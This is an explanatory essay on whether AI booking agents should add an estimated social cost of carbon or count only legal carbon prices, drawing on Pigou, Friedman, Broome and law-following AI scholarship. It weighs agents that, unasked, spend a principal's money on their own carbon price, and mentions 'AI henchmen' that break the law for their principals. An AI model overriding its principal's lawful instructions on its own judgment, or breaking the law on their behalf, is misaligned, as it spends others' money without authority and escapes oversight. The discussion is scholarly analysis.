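# Should AI agents apply a social cost of carbon or count only the carbon prices set by law?

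## Two ways an AI agent can count carbon emissions

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone and can buy and book things. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) reports that Booking.com launched an agent in September 2026 that books trips, concert tickets and restaurants. United Airlines has barred AI agents from booking flights for its customers, according to *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026). Much of what such agents buy causes carbon dioxide emissions, which harm people other than the buyer. An agent can use market prices, which include any carbon taxes and permit costs, or it can add its own estimate of the harm each tonne does.

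Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent for the best-value flight between two cities and says nothing about climate. In this invented example, flight A costs $400 and emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per passenger, while flight B costs $460 and emits 0.5 tonnes. Neither fare includes a carbon price. A legal-price agent, which counts emissions only as far as the law has priced them, books A and saves its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) $60. A shadow-pricing agent adds an estimated cost per tonne of emissions to each fare before comparing them. If a fare already includes a carbon price, the agent should add only the difference between that price and the estimate. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a figure of $190 a tonne in 2023. At that rate, the 0.4 tonnes saved by choosing B are worth $76, which is more than the extra $60 in fare, so the shadow-pricing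 agent books B. The traveller pays the extra $60, and other people avoid $76 of harm if the estimate is right.

The choice flips at $150 a tonne, which is the extra fare divided by the tonnes saved ($60 ÷ 0.4).

| Carbon price the agent adds, per tonne | Flight A, fare plus carbon | Flight B, fare plus carbon | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $400 | $460 | A |
| $120 | $508 | $520 | A |
| $150 | $535 | $535 | Tie |
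| $190 | $571 | $555 | B |

A shadow-pricing agent therefore only needs to know whether the figure for the harm is above or below $150, which will be easy for many pairs of flights. In a test of this kind, *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) offers a language model four round trips from New York to Los Angeles, each with a fare and an emissions figure. The cleanest flight emits 410 kg and costs $400, $420 or $440, depending on the version of the test. Its cheapest rival emits 450 kg and costs $400. At $400, any sensible agent takes the cleanest flight. At $420, the buyer pays $20 to avoid 40 kg, or $500 a tonne, and at $440 the rate is $1,000 a tonne. An agent that adds $190 a tonne would book the dirtier flight in both cases, as would a legal-price agent. A model that picks the cleanest flight at $440 is acting on a carbon price more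 than five times the EPA's.

Travellers normally don't mention climate when they ask an agent to book a trip. In *Seeking Value*, Mills (2026) gives the example of a request to book a trip within company policy, which doesn't specify whose policy applies or which restrictions govern the booking. The agent has to fill such gaps before it can pay for anything, and it may fill them with preferences that nobody chose, so an agent without a rule for emissions won't necessarily count only the carbon prices set by law. *PriceBench* (2026) tested 28 language models from eight providers as booking agents, showing each model every pair of options in both orders to detect any habit of picking the first. The more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences over price and quality, but capability did not predict what those preferences were. The benchmark covers price, quality and brand,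 so it is only indirect evidence about carbon, but it suggests that better models won't all arrive at the same trade-off by themselves.

### Externalities and Pigou's tax

Economists call the harm from the extra 0.4 tonnes an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it. The classic treatment is in Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*. Pigou described cases in which one person, while providing a paid service to another, incidentally helps people who cannot be made to pay or harms people who cannot get compensation. One of his examples was factory smoke, which in large towns damaged buildings and vegetables and raised the neighbours' bills for laundry, cleaning and artificial light. In the flight example, the airline and the traveller are the two parties to the transaction, and both are content with it.

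Because the buyer and seller are content with their deal, they won't fix the problem themselves. Pigou pointed out that a landlord and tenant can resolve a conflict between them with a new contract, but a contract between buyer and seller won't cure an injury to somebody else. The state can address it by taxing the activity that causes the injury, or by paying a bounty for one that does good. Pigou cited the special taxes on alcohol and the British petrol duty, which paid for the roads motorists wore out.

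Later textbooks made this an exact rule, that the tax should equal the harm done by one more unit. In the flight example, let the tax be *t* and the harm be *h*, both in dollars per tonne, and suppose the airlines pass the whole tax on in their fares. The traveller prefers B when 0.4*t* is more than $60, and people as a whole gain from the switch when 0.4*h* is more than $60. These two conditions coincide for every pair of flights, whatever the fares, only when *t* equals *h*. With a tax of $50 and a harm of $190, A is $40 cheaper, so the traveller takes it even though B would avoid $76 of harm for $60. With a tax of $190 and a harm of $100, the traveller takes B, which is a waste because it costs $60 more before tax and avoids only $40 of harm.

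If a carbon tax equaled the harm from emissions, the legal-price agent and the shadow-pricing agent would always book the same flight, because the shadow-pricing agent would have nothing to add to the fare. They can choose differently only when the legal price is below or above that harm.

Knowledge Problem's *Pigou As Public Choice Economist, Not a Pigouvian* argues that Pigou doubted politicians could get the calculations right and expected them to write loopholes for favoured groups. That is a commentator's reading, and Pigou's chapter on externalities is fairly favourable to intervention. But the chapter also warns of "the necessary imperfection of all human institutions" when it considers letting a court set farm rents.

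With a shadow-pricing agent, one party to the deal holds back voluntarily, an approach to which Pigou gave little weight. He acknowledged that many English landlords treated their tenants better than the law required. But if tenants could always have counted on such restraint, the long development of laws to compensate them would have been unnecessary.

### The price the law sets

A carbon price here means what the law makes an emitter pay per tonne of carbon dioxide. It can be the rate of a carbon tax or the price of an emission permit, according to *Annex I* (2022) by the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. With a tax, the government sets the price and lets emissions adjust, while with a permit system it caps total emissions and lets the price adjust. The government divides the cap into permits, which it auctions or hands out free. Each emitter must surrender permits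 to match its emissions and may sell any left over. In 2026 the World Bank's *Carbon Pricing Dashboard* counts 47 carbon taxes and 40 permit systems in operation.

The distinction matters to someone who wants a booking to reduce emissions, because under a fixed cap, a permit that one airline doesn't need can go to another emitter. Neither kind of price measures the harm from emissions. A legislature can set a tax at any rate it can pass, while a permit price depends on how tight the cap is and how much it costs firms to cut emissions.

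The legal-price agent compares only the fares. If a tax pushes A's fare above B's, the agent books B. Businesses also decide this way. Kanbur (2018), in *Shadow Pricing*, calls it natural for a private businessman to cost inputs and value sales at prevailing market prices, since those prices determine his profit.

### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the estimated present value of all the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In principle it includes every effect of climate change on people, good and bad. The EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) lists farm output, health, flood damage, natural disasters, disruption to energy systems, conflict, migration and the services that ecosystems provide. In practice modellers can't price all of these, and any damage they leave out counts as zero. The EPA concludes that its figures are probably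 too low.

The estimate is for one additional tonne on top of what the world is already emitting, not total climate damage divided by total tonnes. Under the IPCC's definition, the value depends on an assumed path of global emissions. It also changes with the year the tonne is emitted. The $190 is the EPA's value for a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars.

Much of the harm from carbon emissions will fall on people who haven't been born yet. The EPA's models project the warming from a pulse of carbon dioxide, along with the world's population and income, through 2300. Nearly everyone who will be alive for most of that period is still unborn. Unlike Pigou's townspeople, who could complain about the smoke or move away from it, a person born in 2120 can't bargain with an airline in 2026, sue it, boycott it or vote to tax it. The IPCC notes in its entry on inter-generational equity that past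 and present emissions impose costs and benefits on people in the future.

Their losses enter the calculation through the discount rate, the yearly rate at which an analyst scales down future harm to a present value. At a constant 2 percent, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $14 today. The EPA uses rates that change over time and reports results for three starting rates. Starting at 2 percent gives the $190 figure. Starting at 2.5 percent gives $120, which is low enough that the shadow-pricing agent books flight A instead.

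### What makes a price a shadow price

A shadow price is a price that a decision-maker applies even though nobody pays it. The IPCC's *Glossary, Acronyms and Chemical Symbols*, from its Fifth Assessment Report, describes shadow pricing as valuing things at what one more unit is worth to society when markets and regulation don't price them, or price them only partly.

Governments already do this with carbon. NSW Treasury's *Carbon emissions in the Investment Framework* (2024) requires agencies of the Australian state of New South Wales to include emissions in the cost-benefit analysis of any capital project costing A$100 million or more. They value a tonne at A$130 in the 2025 financial year, rising to A$350 by 2039. The Treasury says the values are for internal use and will not affect prices in the broader economy. Contractors are not charged the A$130, but it could affect whether an agency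 chooses a road or a railway.

The New South Wales Treasury, however, derived its figure from the cost of meeting the state's legislated emissions targets, so it is not a social cost of carbon. The Treasury chose this method partly because estimates of damage vary so widely between jurisdictions. The EPA warns against confusing the two measures, because the cost of reaching a target can help in comparing ways to reach it but doesn't value the damage. An instruction to "use a shadow price for carbon" therefore doesn't give an agent a number, since someone still has to say whether the price should represent harm or the cost of meeting a target.

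The World Bank is more cautious. E3G's *Shadow carbon pricing* describes guidance under which the bank's economists calculate a project's value with no carbon price, a low one and a high one. Where relevant, they also calculate a "switching value", the counterpart of the $150 in the flight example. The bank's guidance says that the results should inform managers and the board, not automatically determine which projects are chosen. A booking agent that acts alone uses the result to choose a ticket without anyone reviewing it first.

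### Harm, law and permission

People often confuse three questions: how much harm a tonne of carbon emissions does, what price the law puts on it, and what an AI agent may do about the difference.

Estimating the harm from emissions takes climate science, economics and a judgment about how much future people count. The estimate would stay the same if every carbon tax were repealed. Legal carbon prices are on public record for each country. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) puts the average carbon price at nearly $21 a tonne. At that rate, the 0.4-tonne difference between the two flights would narrow the $60 fare gap by only $8.40, far too little to change the booking. A low legal price is weak evidence that the harm is low, because legislatures also consider fuel bills and elections when they set carbon prices.

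Neither figure determines what the agent may do. Someone can accept $190 as the best available estimate and still want the agent to book A, because the traveller asked for value and the $60 is the traveller's money. They might also doubt that booking B lowers emissions at all. Conversely, an employee who thinks $190 is absurdly high might not object to a company travel agent that applies it, if the company chose the figure and pays the fares. An agent that is unsure of its instructions can tell the traveller that B costs $60 more and saves 0.4 tonnes, and ask which to book.

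## The case for counting only what the law prices

An agent that books flight B spends $60 of the traveller's money for the benefit of people the traveller never mentioned, at a rate per tonne that no legislature has enacted. Defenders of legal prices can object on four grounds. Trading costs today against future harm is a political decision that legislatures have the authority to make. The agent is handling its principal's money and owes the principal loyalty within the law. Legal prices are public, predictable and the same for everyone. And an agent that corrects one externality on its own judgment has no clear limit on which others it should correct.

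Much of this argument comes from the economist Milton Friedman's essay *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), and legal scholars have recently made related points about AI agents. Friedman was writing about company executives, and the legal scholars worry mainly about AI agents that break the law, so neither argument applies directly to an agent booking a lawful flight.

### Friedman's division of labour

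Friedman argues that a company's manager is the agent of its owners and should run it as they wish. They usually want to make as much money as possible within the basic rules of society, which he says include ethical custom as well as law. One of his examples is an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law requires and more than the company's own interests justify. The money comes from shareholders if profits fall, from customers if prices rise and from employees if wages fall. Any of them could have spent it on cleaner air themselves. If the executive spends it differently than they would have, he has in effect taxed them and decided how to spend the proceeds.

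Friedman objected mainly on principle. He argued that taxing and spending are jobs for government, and that democracies control them through elections, legislatures and courts. Shareholders choose an executive to serve their interests, which gives him no standing to legislate for anyone. Friedman also doubted that executives would know what to do. An executive who holds down prices to fight inflation may only push spending elsewhere, and running a company doesn't teach him how much cost it is fair to impose for that purpose.

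So government decides how much pollution control is worth and writes the answer into law, and firms pursue profit under those rules. Friedman's essay allows for exceptions to its headline, that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. People often reduce the essay to that headline, but Elrick and Thies point out that its exact wording appears nowhere else in his writings. The founders of a hospital can hire a manager to provide care instead of making a profit, and a sole proprietor who gives up profit for a social cause is spending his own money, which Friedman thought was his right.

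Suppose the booking agent is in the executive's position and the traveller is in the owners'. If the agent adds $190 a tonne without asking, this works like a private tax of $60 on the trip. An agent that made a million such bookings a year would redirect $60 million of its users' money. The comparison with a tax is loose because the $60 goes to the airline that operates flight B rather than to a treasury, but the traveller still pays it.

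Friedman's doubt about expertise applies less well to AI agents. A booking agent can look up the EPA's figure without being a climate economist, but someone still has to choose that figure over other estimates and work out whether booking B lowers emissions at all.

### Loyalty within the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument as it applies to AI agents in *Law-Following AI*. They want designers to build agents that serve their principals loyally but refuse to break the law for them, unlike "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever it helps the principal and they expect to get away with it. The laws they consider most important for an agent to follow include the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. They think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government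 power, and they are unsure when to require law-following elsewhere. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) remain cautious, calling the idea "plausibly desirable" in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

A developer could also restrain a loyal agent with ethical values the developer chooses. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law. As an example of how chosen values can go wrong, they cite Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 after Google had tried to make its pictures of people more varied. They argue that law has more legitimacy in a republic than any other single source of values. People also agree more about where to find the law than about where to find ethics, and courts can settle disputes over what the law means.

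O'Keefe and colleagues don't argue that agents should count only legal carbon prices, though their reasoning could easily be extended that far. A social cost of carbon depends heavily on how much future people count, so an agent that applies one unasked overrides a lawful request because of a value judgment. But O'Keefe and colleagues deny that law should be the only limit on an AI agent, and they leave room for agents to do their own moral reasoning. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) calls compliance with the law necessary for safe and ethical AI but not sufficient, because the law doesn't address many important questions. An agent that obeys every law and also adds $190 a tonne for carbon still meets that minimum.

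The best reply is that only the principal may decide to do more than the law requires. The law also lets the traveller give $60 to charity, but that doesn't permit a booking agent to make the donation. Kolt and colleagues describe proposals to give AI systems a fiduciary duty of loyalty, like a trustee's, which would require them to act strictly in their users' best interests while avoiding wrongdoing. They also note that agency law, which governs people who act for others, sometimes requires an agent to ask the principal for clarification.

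Loyalty can also require an agent to count more than the legal price. Friedman asked whether an executive spends the owners' money differently from how they would have spent it. By that test, a travel agent that compares only fares is disloyal if the company has told it to add $190 a tonne for carbon. Loyalty therefore supports legal prices only as a default, for principals who have said nothing about carbon. Even then, it assumes that someone who asks for the best value means value to themselves. That is probably a fair assumption for most bookings. A traveller who wants to pay for lower emissions can easily say so, though the people harmed by the emissions have no way to instruct the agent.

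The history of agency law seems to support applying a social cost of carbon. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which analyses a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, quotes them as writing that agency law developed to stop principals from profiting by using agents to push harms onto others. A traveller who saves $60 by taking flight A while other people bear an extra $76 of harm looks like an example. But the quoted passage is about an agent's own duty to obey the law, and so about harms that come from breaking it, and flying on A is legal. The passage weakens the idea that an agent owes nothing to outsiders, but it doesn't show that the agent must count harm to them at $190 a tonne.

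### People without a vote

If loyalty gives only a default, the case depends more on the authority of legislatures. Kolt and colleagues give several reasons to trust law over the rules that AI companies write for their models. Law-making gives opposing interests a way to settle their differences. The public can write to legislators and comment on draft regulations, and officials often have to justify their decisions. Ideally, legislators would set a carbon tax after drivers, steelworkers and coastal towns had all made their case, but an agent that picks its own carbon price goes through no similar process.

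But most of the people with something to lose can't take part in political decisions because they haven't been born yet. *Enfranchising the future* (Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey, 2019) quotes the UN's 1987 Brundtland Report as saying that "future generations do not vote; they have no political or financial power".

Thompson (2010), in *Representing future generations*, calls democracies' bias toward the present "presentism" and traces it to four causes. People prefer benefits now to benefits later. Under democratic theory, representatives should listen to the citizens whom a law will affect, but only living citizens can speak to them. Politicians hold office for a limited time and want results within it. Many democracies also favour the old, who outnumber the young. Thompson argues that voters' concern for their grandchildren is not enough to correct this bias, because such ties weaken for more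 distant generations, while many policies have their largest effects a century or more away. He also rejects the argument that future people will be rich enough to look after themselves, because some of the damage is irreversible and better technology may not be fair compensation for it.

Defenders of legal prices can reply that democracies do better by future generations than autocracies do on forests, public finances and early childhood education, according to *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Thompson himself thinks presentism is partly a virtue, since democracies are less inclined than other governments to sacrifice living people to a distant ideal. Some theorists go further and deny that future people have any right to a say. As Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey explain, these theorists give a say only to people whom a decision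 legally binds, and today's climate policies affect future people without binding them. The more common view is that anyone affected by a decision has a right to a say in it.

Nobody has authorised a booking agent to speak for people in 2120. Unborn people can't appoint or dismiss a representative, and Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey warn that those who claim the role may use it to push their own agenda. They survey remedies within the legal system. Finland's parliament has a Committee for the Future, and Hungary created a commissioner for future generations. In a 1993 case, the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children sue over logging licences on behalf of generations yet unborn. If such bodies persuaded a legislature to raise the carbon price, an agent that counts only legal prices would apply the higher price. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, nevertheless expects future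 generations to remain inadequately represented.

The replies are a better defence of the legislature's right to decide than of its decisions. A court's verdict binds even people who think it mistaken. Likewise, a defender of legal prices can accept that a carbon tax is unfair to people not yet born and still want agents to stick to it. But that defender can't then cite the tax as evidence of how much those people's losses matter. An agent can also avoid harming people without representing them. A taxi driver who goes slower than the speed limit past a school uses up the passenger's time, and few passengers would ask who authorised it. They might ask that question if the driver took a detour that cost them $60, so the size of the sacrifice matters as well as the authority for it.

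### Lobbying and deadlock

Living people don't have equal influence over the carbon price either. The Waxman–Markey bill of 2009 would have capped emissions across the US economy and created a market in permits. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute. The bill passed the House but failed in the Senate.

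In *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy*, Meng and Rode (2019) combined US lobbying records with forecasts of how the bill would change the value of listed companies. They found that firms expecting to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than firms expecting to gain. Using a game-theoretic model, they estimated that lobbying cut the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, at an expected cost to society of $60 billion. That implies a cost of about $460 billion if the bill failed ($60 billion ÷ 0.13).

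The 13 points come from a model and could be far off. The dollar figure also depends on an estimate of climate damage, so anyone who distrusts such estimates won't accept it. The finding about which side lobbied better doesn't depend on one, and it is damaging enough on its own. If emitters can push the legal price down, an agent that follows that price carries their influence into every booking. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that law can reflect differences in power, and that the businesses a law is meant to control may end up controlling it.

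A defender can reply that lobbying would continue if AI agents started setting carbon prices. Airlines and oil companies would have a strong incentive to lobby the companies that build the agents, where outsiders can see much less of what happens than they can in a legislature. Meng and Rode were able to study legislative lobbying because it left records.

The failure of Waxman–Markey also shows that the law may lack a carbon price for reasons other than a judgment that emissions do no harm. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy*, an account by one of the study's two researchers, says that Democrats withdrew the bill from the Senate in the summer of 2010, when they were a few votes short. Besides lobbying, it lists as reasons President Obama's decision to put health care first, the rise of the Tea Party, and the death of Senator Ted Kennedy, which left the Democrats without the majority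 they needed to overcome a filibuster.

Friedman wrote that people who say a problem is too urgent to wait for politics have failed to persuade a majority and want to get by undemocratic means what they couldn't get by democratic ones. That fits Waxman–Markey poorly, since a majority of the House voted for it. An argument from O'Keefe and colleagues fits better, though they don't apply it to carbon. They cite a Supreme Court opinion according to which the framers of the US Constitution divided the legislature so that new laws would need very broad support. On that view, a bill that narrowly fails to pass has failed for a legitimate reason.

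The higher the bar for passing laws, the less anyone can infer when no law passes. A system that demands very broad support will leave some harms unpriced even though most legislators want to price them. The safest defense of counting only legal prices is that doing so implies no conclusion about the harm. The agent is only declining to add a charge of its own that the Senate did not impose. This position is consistent, but its defenders have to accept that leaving the decision to politics means the agent will sometimes book flights whose harm outweighs the money they save.

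### One price for everyone

Legal prices also have practical advantages. The airline, the traveller and the traveller's competitors can all look up a carbon tax, and they all pay the same rate on the emissions it covers. If a firm's purchasing agent instead adds $190 a tonne on its own initiative, the firm pays more for cleaner freight while a rival with a different agent does not. Friedman made a similar point about executives, whose customers can leave for less scrupulous competitors.

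A legal-price agent is also easy to keep up to date. Kolt and colleagues observe that when legislators amend the law, the target of an AI system designed to follow it changes too. If a government introduced a carbon tax of $50 a tonne and airlines passed it on, flight A would cost $445 and flight B $485, and the legal-price agent would only need to read the new fares. A shadow-pricing agent would need to know each flight's emissions and how much carbon tax its fare already included. Kolt and colleagues describe working out which country's law applies as complicated for AI systems in general, but the legal-price agent doesn't have to do this for carbon taxes because the seller already has.

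Any published carbon price would have some of these advantages. The EPA's estimate of $190 a tonne was as public as a tax rate, and if all agents used it, they would apply the same rate to every booking. A shadow price could be more uniform than legal prices, which vary between countries although a tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted. Legal prices are also only partly predictable, because permit prices move with the market and a new government can repeal a tax.

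No one is obliged to use a published estimate. One developer could choose $190, another $120, and a third no figure at all, so the same traveller would get different flights from different agents. This is a realistic worry, because the 28 models in *PriceBench* already differ in how they trade price against quality. It is an argument against letting each developer choose its own figure, but a weaker one against an industry standard or a government instruction that sets a single figure.

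### Where an agent would stop

Besides emitting carbon, flights impose other costs on outsiders, such as noise and air pollution around airports. An agent that charges for carbon needs a reason to leave out the noise, and if it includes the noise, someone will ask about the airline's treatment of its staff. Friedman feared that the doctrine of social responsibility, taken seriously, would extend politics to every human activity. *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?*, from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, raises the same difficulty by asking whether shoppers who may use their buying power to make companies reduce carbon emissions may also use it to control what pharmacies stock. People who welcome the first kind of pressure may well hate the second. Applying this to AI agents is again an extension, but an easy one, since an agent could act for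 millions of shoppers at once.

Correcting one externality and ignoring the rest can also make things worse. Suppose flight B lands at night over a city and does $30 more noise damage per passenger than flight A. Choosing B costs the traveller $60 and the neighbours $30, and avoids $76 of climate damage, for a net loss of $14. An agent that counted only carbon would book B and report a benefit of $16.

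This warning is fair, but it also applies to legal prices. A government that taxes noise but not carbon has corrected one externality and ignored another, and an agent that follows its prices will make the same mistake. Even without an obvious stopping point, an agent could count only harms that are large, that it can measure from the information it has, and for which a public body has published a value. Carbon meets those conditions better than most externalities because emissions do the same damage wherever they occur, whereas the harm from aircraft noise depends on who lives under the flight path.

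A defender of counting only legal prices can reply that somebody still has to choose those conditions, and that voters can remove a legislator who chooses them badly. This is a good reply, but it makes the worry about where to stop another appeal to the authority of legislatures. The same problems with votes and lobbying apply, so the worry adds little to the argument from legislative authority.

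### Standards, liability and disclosure

The strict version of the position counts emissions only where a tax or permit has raised the price. But governments also respond to the harm from emissions by setting standards, holding people liable for damage in court, and requiring some companies to disclose what they emit. A broader version would take these measures into account too. It has a better claim to follow the legislature's decisions, because a legislature that chose a standard over a tax has still acted on the harm.

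Even under the strict version, an agent has to obey legal standards and not treat them as prices. O'Keefe and colleagues compare their AI henchman to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who on one reading cares about the law only because of the penalties for breaking it. A freight agent might be able to save its principal $2,000 by hiring a carrier that burns a banned fuel, with a 10 percent chance of a $5,000 fine. The expected fine is $500, so an agent that treats every legal rule as a price will hire the carrier. But paying the fine doesn't make the fuel legal, whereas paying a carbon tax satisfies the law. An agent that ignores such a ban can't justify counting only legal prices by appealing to the authority of the legislature that passed the ban.

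Some governments require a shadow price for carbon, as New South Wales does for its large capital projects. An AI agent preparing the cost-benefit analysis for an agency there has to use the Treasury's figure. An agent that counted only carbon prices set by law would leave that figure out and get the analysis wrong.

Liability is harder to use. If a court might make the principal pay damages, a loyal agent should count the expected cost as it would any other. That cost is difficult to estimate for greenhouse gases because, as Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey note, courts struggle to trace environmental harm closely enough to say who is liable. They also describe the Urgenda case of 2015, in which a Dutch court ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 percent by the end of 2020. The court recognised the harm, but it set no price per tonne and directed its order to the state,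 so a booking agent can't use the ruling to add a carbon cost to a fare.

When the law requires disclosure, the agent's job is mostly to pass the information on. Legislators who make airlines publish each flight's emissions presumably want passengers to see them. If an agent reads the page for the passenger and reports only the fare, the passenger never sees the emissions. An agent following the broader version would mention the 0.4 tonnes and still book flight A unless the passenger objected.

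The broader version runs into difficulty if the agent tries to turn all this into money. Suppose a standard for cars makes manufacturers spend $300 to avoid two tonnes of emissions, which implies a value of $150 a tonne, while a standard for boilers implies $40. Neither figure is the legislature's estimate of the harm a tonne does, and neither was meant for flights. An agent that adds one of them to a fare is again choosing its own carbon price.

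## The case for applying an estimated social cost of carbon

The argument for a shadow price starts with the harm that emissions do to other people. Flight A's extra 0.4 tonnes will damage somebody's crops, health or property. The law usually makes emitters pay much less than the cost of that damage, and in the original flight example it makes them pay nothing. An agent that compares only the fares therefore saves its principal $60 while imposing about $76 of damage on strangers. The $76 is a rough estimate, but using it may still be more accurate than counting the harm as zero.

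The philosophers and economists who developed the parts of this argument were writing about people and companies, not AI agents, and they disagree about what follows from it. The philosopher John Broome, one of them, gives reasons that could lead an agent to book flight A and deal with the carbon emissions separately.

### A duty not to harm others

Broome (2012), in *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, distinguishes two kinds of moral duty. The duty of goodness is to make the world better. A person owes duties of justice to particular people, and these include a duty not to harm them. In his example, a surgeon kills a hospital visitor and uses the visitor's organs to save five patients. The surgeon has saved more lives than she took but has still acted wrongly, so a harm can't simply be weighed against the benefits.

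Broome uses a deliberately rough calculation by David Frame, a researcher in New Zealand, to show that emissions do serious harm. An average person born in a rich country in 1950 will emit about 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a lifetime, which will shorten people's lives by some months in total. Over an 80-year life, that is 10 tonnes a year, and each year's emissions take away a day or two. At that rate, the 0.4-tonne difference between flights A and B would shorten people's lives by one or two hours in total.

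Broome argues that this harm is unjust. Emitters cause it by what they do, not by failing to help. They know that they cause it, mostly do so for their own benefit, and don't compensate anyone. Today's rich also harm poor people and future generations while suffering little in return, unlike drivers in a traffic jam, who delay one another about equally. Most of this applies to a traveller who takes flight A to save $60. The traveller may not know that flight A emits an extra 0.4 tonnes, but an agent that has read both flights' emissions figures could easily mention it.

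The duty of goodness wouldn't justify paying for flight B. Broome estimates that a person could cancel a year's emissions for a few hundred dollars and so extend people's lives by a day or two. A charity that treats tuberculosis could use the same money to cure someone, adding years or decades to that person's life. An agent built to do the most good with the traveller's $60 would book flight A and send the money to the charity. Anyone who defends paying for flight B therefore needs a reason, such as the duty not to harm, to treat the traveller's own emissions differently from the world's other troubles.

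But that duty doesn't lead directly to a price of $190 a tonne. Broome thinks people should cause no net emissions unless they compensate the victims. He considers compensation impractical, because the victims are a large part of humanity over a long period and nobody knows how much to pay them. He mentions the economist William Nordhaus's 2008 calculation that $7.40 invested at 5.5 percent a year would cover the harm from a tonne, but doubts the figure is reliable. The EPA's later estimate is about 25 times as high. Broome recommends offsetting instead, which means paying someone to remove a tonne, or emit one tonne less, for every tonne one emits. In 2012 he put the cost at about $10 a tonne.

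At that price, the traveller could take flight A and offset all 0.9 tonnes for $9, bringing the total to $409. Flight B with offsets would cost $465. The agent would book A without having to know the social cost of carbon. B becomes cheaper only if offsets cost more than $150 a tonne, the same figure at which the booking changed before.

A lot therefore depends on whether cheap offsets are genuine. Broome concedes that it is hard to be sure the reduction someone pays for really happens, and that people who plant trees must keep the carbon out of the air even after their own deaths. If only permanent removal counts, and it costs more than $150 a tonne, the duty he describes favours flight B.

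*Climate Matters Pro Tanto, Does It Matter All Things Considered* replies to Broome that individuals have, at most, a duty to do as little injustice as they can, rather than none at all. Someone whose clothes come from a sweatshop may have a more urgent use for $60 than reducing their carbon footprint. This weakens the demand for a zero footprint, but it makes estimates of harm more useful, because people can't compare injustices without some idea of their size.

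### Profiting from market failures

The philosopher Joseph Heath argues for a duty to outsiders without taking sides in moral theory. According to a review of his book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), he derives his rules for business from the market itself, not from rights or the greatest happiness of the greatest number. Under the right conditions, competition leads to an outcome in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, and this is a large part of what excuses firms for pursuing their own profit. A firm loses that excuse if it makes its money because the conditions fail, for instance by pushing costs onto outsiders.

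*Weeding Out Flawed Versions of Shareholder Primacy* (Mejia 2019) lists several duties that follow from Heath's view: firms should absorb the costs they impose on outsiders, compete only on price and quality, and not lobby against rules designed to correct market failures. The duty about lobbying weakens one defence of counting only legal carbon prices, because a company that helped defeat the Waxman–Markey bill can't reasonably cite the missing carbon price as permission to ignore its emissions.

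Heath writes mainly about managers, and the traveller is a customer. But *What's the Point of Efficiency* argues that his approach can't be only about managers' professional duties, because markets wouldn't tend toward efficient results if everyone except managers exploited market failures. On this reading, the traveller has the duty too, and an agent that hunts for the cheapest fare helps the traveller neglect it.

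Heath's approach suits a social cost of carbon better than Broome's, because a buyer can't absorb a cost without knowing its size. But a shadow price only makes the buyer choose as if they had to pay it, and nobody collects the money. The traveller who takes flight B still emits 0.5 tonnes and does $95 of harm at the EPA's figure, and the victims receive nothing. An economist can accept that, because avoiding the remaining harm might cost more than it is worth, but in Broome's view the traveller still owes something.

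### People who care about more than money

Friedman thought managers should run a company as its owners wish, and assumed that owners usually want profit. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) agree that managers should follow the owners' wishes but dispute his assumption about what those wishes are. Shareholders are ordinary people, and some pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken. Hart and Zingales ask why someone who would spend $100 to prevent $120 worth of pollution wouldn't want a company to do the same with its shareholders' money.

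In their model, each person gives harm to others a weight, λ, when making a decision they feel responsible for. The weight ranges from 0, for someone who ignores the harm, to 1, for someone who counts it in full. A shareholder votes for the clean option when λ times the harm it avoids is greater than the profit it gives up. By the same formula, the traveller prefers flight B when λ × $76 is more than $60, so λ has to be above 0.79.

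An agent that adds the full $190 a tonne acts as if λ were 1. A traveller who gives strangers' losses half the weight of their own, which is fairly generous, would count carbon at $95 a tonne and take flight A. So the finding that people care about more than money supports some carbon price for many of them, but not necessarily the full social cost of carbon. However, people in the model give harm no weight when they don't feel responsible for the decision. A traveller who hands the booking to an agent may never think about emissions, yet might choose flight B if asked, so not mentioning emissions is poor evidence that they don't care about them.

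Hart and Zingales recommend that shareholders vote on such questions. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn't Maximize Only Profits*, the advantage is that shareholders who care only about profit will vote down any proposal that reduces it, and managers don't get to choose a social goal by themselves. A booking agent can simply ask the traveller, because it serves only one. Hart and Zingales's *The New Corporate Governance* describes a dramatic rise in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, including pressure for actions that may lower a company's market value.

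Friedman also argued that companies should make money and let people do good with it separately. Hart and Zingales agree when a shareholder can undo the harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it, but not when the profit and the damage come from the same act. Their example is Walmart selling the high-capacity magazines that killers have used in mass shootings. Giving the profits to shareholders to spend on gun control may do less good than not selling the magazines.

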